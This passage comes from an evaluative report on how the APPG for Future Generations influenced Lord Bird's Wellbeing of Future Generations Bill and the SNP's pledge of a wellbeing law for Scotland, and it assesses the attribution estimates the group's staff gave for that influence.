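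The staff also introduced Simon Fell, a Conservative MP and another of the group's vice-chairs, to Bird's campaign manager. Fell presented a Commons version of the bill on 21 June 2021. Its second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due that December, but Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations (No. 2) Bill 2021-22* (2021) lists it among the bills that ran out of time. Howe's office, the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, publicised the campaign that year in *Pressure mounts on UK Government to follow Welsh Government*.

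In his reply to Bird's redraft on 25 June, True repeated most of his earlier objections (Parallel Parliament, *All 1 Lord True contributions to the Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill*, 2021). He said the government would create a new public body only if nothing else could do the job, and that officials were already supposed to consider wider social value under the Treasury's spending guidance. He could not see how courts would enforce such general duties. He feared that commissioners with seven-year terms would entrench one view of the future, when the purpose of politics was to settle such differences. He also feared that departments would leave long-term thinking to the commission.

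The bill already partly addressed the last two points. A public body could reject the commission's recommendations if it had a good reason and explained it, and every department would have a minister responsible for future generations. True's doubts about the courts are harder to answer. A judge can easily tell whether a council has published its objectives, but would struggle to say whether it has balanced the present and the future correctly. Although the redraft had removed the burden on companies, it was unlikely to satisfy him because it kept the new public body and the role of the courts.

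The Lords were much friendlier, and only three peers spoke against the bill in that debate. They passed it on 4 February 2022. Bird thanked the group for its "sterling" work and said that certain government departments were very much in favour, according to Parallel Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill Debate* (2022). The Commons listed a second reading for 6 May, but the bill made no further progress. Bird introduced a new version in the next session, but UK Parliament's *Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill* (2022) shows that it had not passed the Lords by October 2023.

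Bills from individual members rarely become law, and Brian and Hilton described them as mostly campaigning devices. By that standard the campaign did fairly well. In January 2021, for instance, 66 MPs from eight parties met its young supporters. Even so, Brian and Hilton suggested in October 2021 that the group put less effort into the bill in its current form and seek smaller changes in the same direction.

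### Howe, Whitford and the SNP

The group's part is easier to trace in Scotland, where it had no existing campaign to join. After one of its events, its staff learned that Philippa Whitford, a Scottish National Party (SNP) MP and vice-chair of the group, wanted a similar law for Scotland. They introduced her to Howe and helped her draft a resolution for the party's conference. Howe spoke at a fringe event there, and Brian attended at Whitford's invitation. The conference passed the resolution by a large majority in November 2020.

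The secretariat then arranged a meeting between Whitford and several organisations, including Carnegie UK, Oxfam Scotland and the Wellbeing Economy Alliance, whose support might help get the bill into the SNP's manifesto. The party, already in government in Scotland, did promise a bill that would require all public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions on people's wellbeing and sustainable development.

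Brian and Hilton date the SNP manifesto to April 2020, but they must mean April 2021. They place it after the November conference, and in August 2020 the group's strategy still listed a place in the manifesto for the May 2021 election as an opportunity.

Whitford's resolution had called for a "Wellbeing of Current and Future Generations" bill, but the manifesto promised a "Wellbeing and Sustainable Development" bill. Brian and Hilton were disappointed by the new title and thought the charities had preferred it. The title still fit the Welsh model, since the Welsh Act is built around sustainable development. The manifesto passage they quote doesn't mention a commissioner. In their account, that plan first appears after the election, when the Scottish Greens joined the government and Patrick Harvie, a Green minister, became responsible for appointing one.

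In 2021 the secretariat put both its attribution share and its counterfactual share for the Scottish policy at 95 per cent. In his 2025 review Hilton lowered the attribution share to 45 per cent because other organisations had kept pressing the Scottish Government. He also lowered the impact rating from medium to low but left the counterfactual share at 95 per cent.

The staff could reasonably claim much of the credit for the resolution. They worked on its text, found Whitford's Welsh adviser and gathered allies for her, and they knew of no other organisation in Scotland asking for future generations to be represented. But the original 95 per cent included Whitford's own work, and she was an SNP politician persuading her own party. The unchanged counterfactual share is harder to accept. Brian and Hilton knew that charities were already campaigning on sustainable development, and the promise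 ended up with the title those charities seem to have wanted. Without the group, the charities might well have won a similar promise, perhaps without any mention of future generations.

Progress after the election was slow. In a 2023 Scottish Government consultation, respondents favoured a duty on public bodies to think long-term but disagreed about the need for a commissioner. The government also proposed making the wellbeing of people "now and in the future" the central purpose of its National Performance Framework, which would encourage long-term thinking without legally requiring it. In March 2024 Howe told the House of Commons Liaison Sub-Committee that she still expected Scotland to be the next country to pass such a law (*Oral evidence*, 2024).

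By December 2025, the bill before the Scottish Parliament was one introduced by Sarah Boyack, an opposition member, with the same title as the bill the SNP government had promised. Hilton thought it was unlikely to pass before the 2026 election, and that a new commissioner was still possible but somewhat unlikely.

### Other contacts with the Welsh commissioners

The other clear link between Howe and the group is the March 2022 seminar, which the group's staff helped Scotland's Futures Forum run. Only five elected politicians attended, including Whitford and Boyack. There is no evidence that the seminar prompted Boyack's bill, and she may have had other reasons for taking up the subject.

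Searches found no other event that the group held with Howe. In December 2023 she appeared in the UK Parliament at an event with a coalition that the School of International Futures had set up to involve young people in national strategy. The school, which promotes long-term thinking in government, had earlier worked with the group on that project and on a scheme for checking the long-term effects of new laws. The school's *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy* includes a picture of Howe at the event, and she now advises the school. None of this shows that she was working with the group.

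The same caution applies to Derek Walker, who succeeded Howe in March 2023. Both contributed to the Commons inquiry into strategic thinking, to which Howe gave evidence in 2024, but a committee of senior MPs ran the inquiry. CSER staff's support for Bird's bill connects the centre to the Welsh model, but not to Howe personally.

### Wellbeing and existential risk

The group's staff looked further ahead than the Welsh Act was meant to. The APPG for Future Generations' *Future Generations Strategy 2020-21* (2020) aimed to benefit people living 200 or more years from now. Staff chose that period because it lay beyond even the longest-term policies of the day. They thought reducing existential risk was the clearest way for present politicians to help those people, and called a culture of long-term thinking "a stepping stone to a focus on existential risk". They also reminded themselves that much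 of their money came from funders particularly interested in such risks.

Howe sometimes spoke on a similar scale, telling the 2022 seminar that 6.75 trillion people might be born over the next 50,000 years. But her examples were road building, walking and cycling, home insulation and local health services, which mostly affect people alive now and their children. Bird's main concern was preventing poverty. All of them could support the same bill because it covered so much, but that breadth was also one of the government's main objections.

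The stepping-stone argument is that officials who have to think 25 years ahead about housing may become more willing to think about engineered pandemics. This is plausible, but the Scottish campaign gives it little support. The SNP's promise covered wellbeing and sustainable development and had no equivalent of the 25-year risk assessment in Bird's bill. A public body could fully meet such duties without considering any existential risk. By 2025 Hilton had moved towards narrower aims and thought that work on specific risks to future generations might have achieved more.
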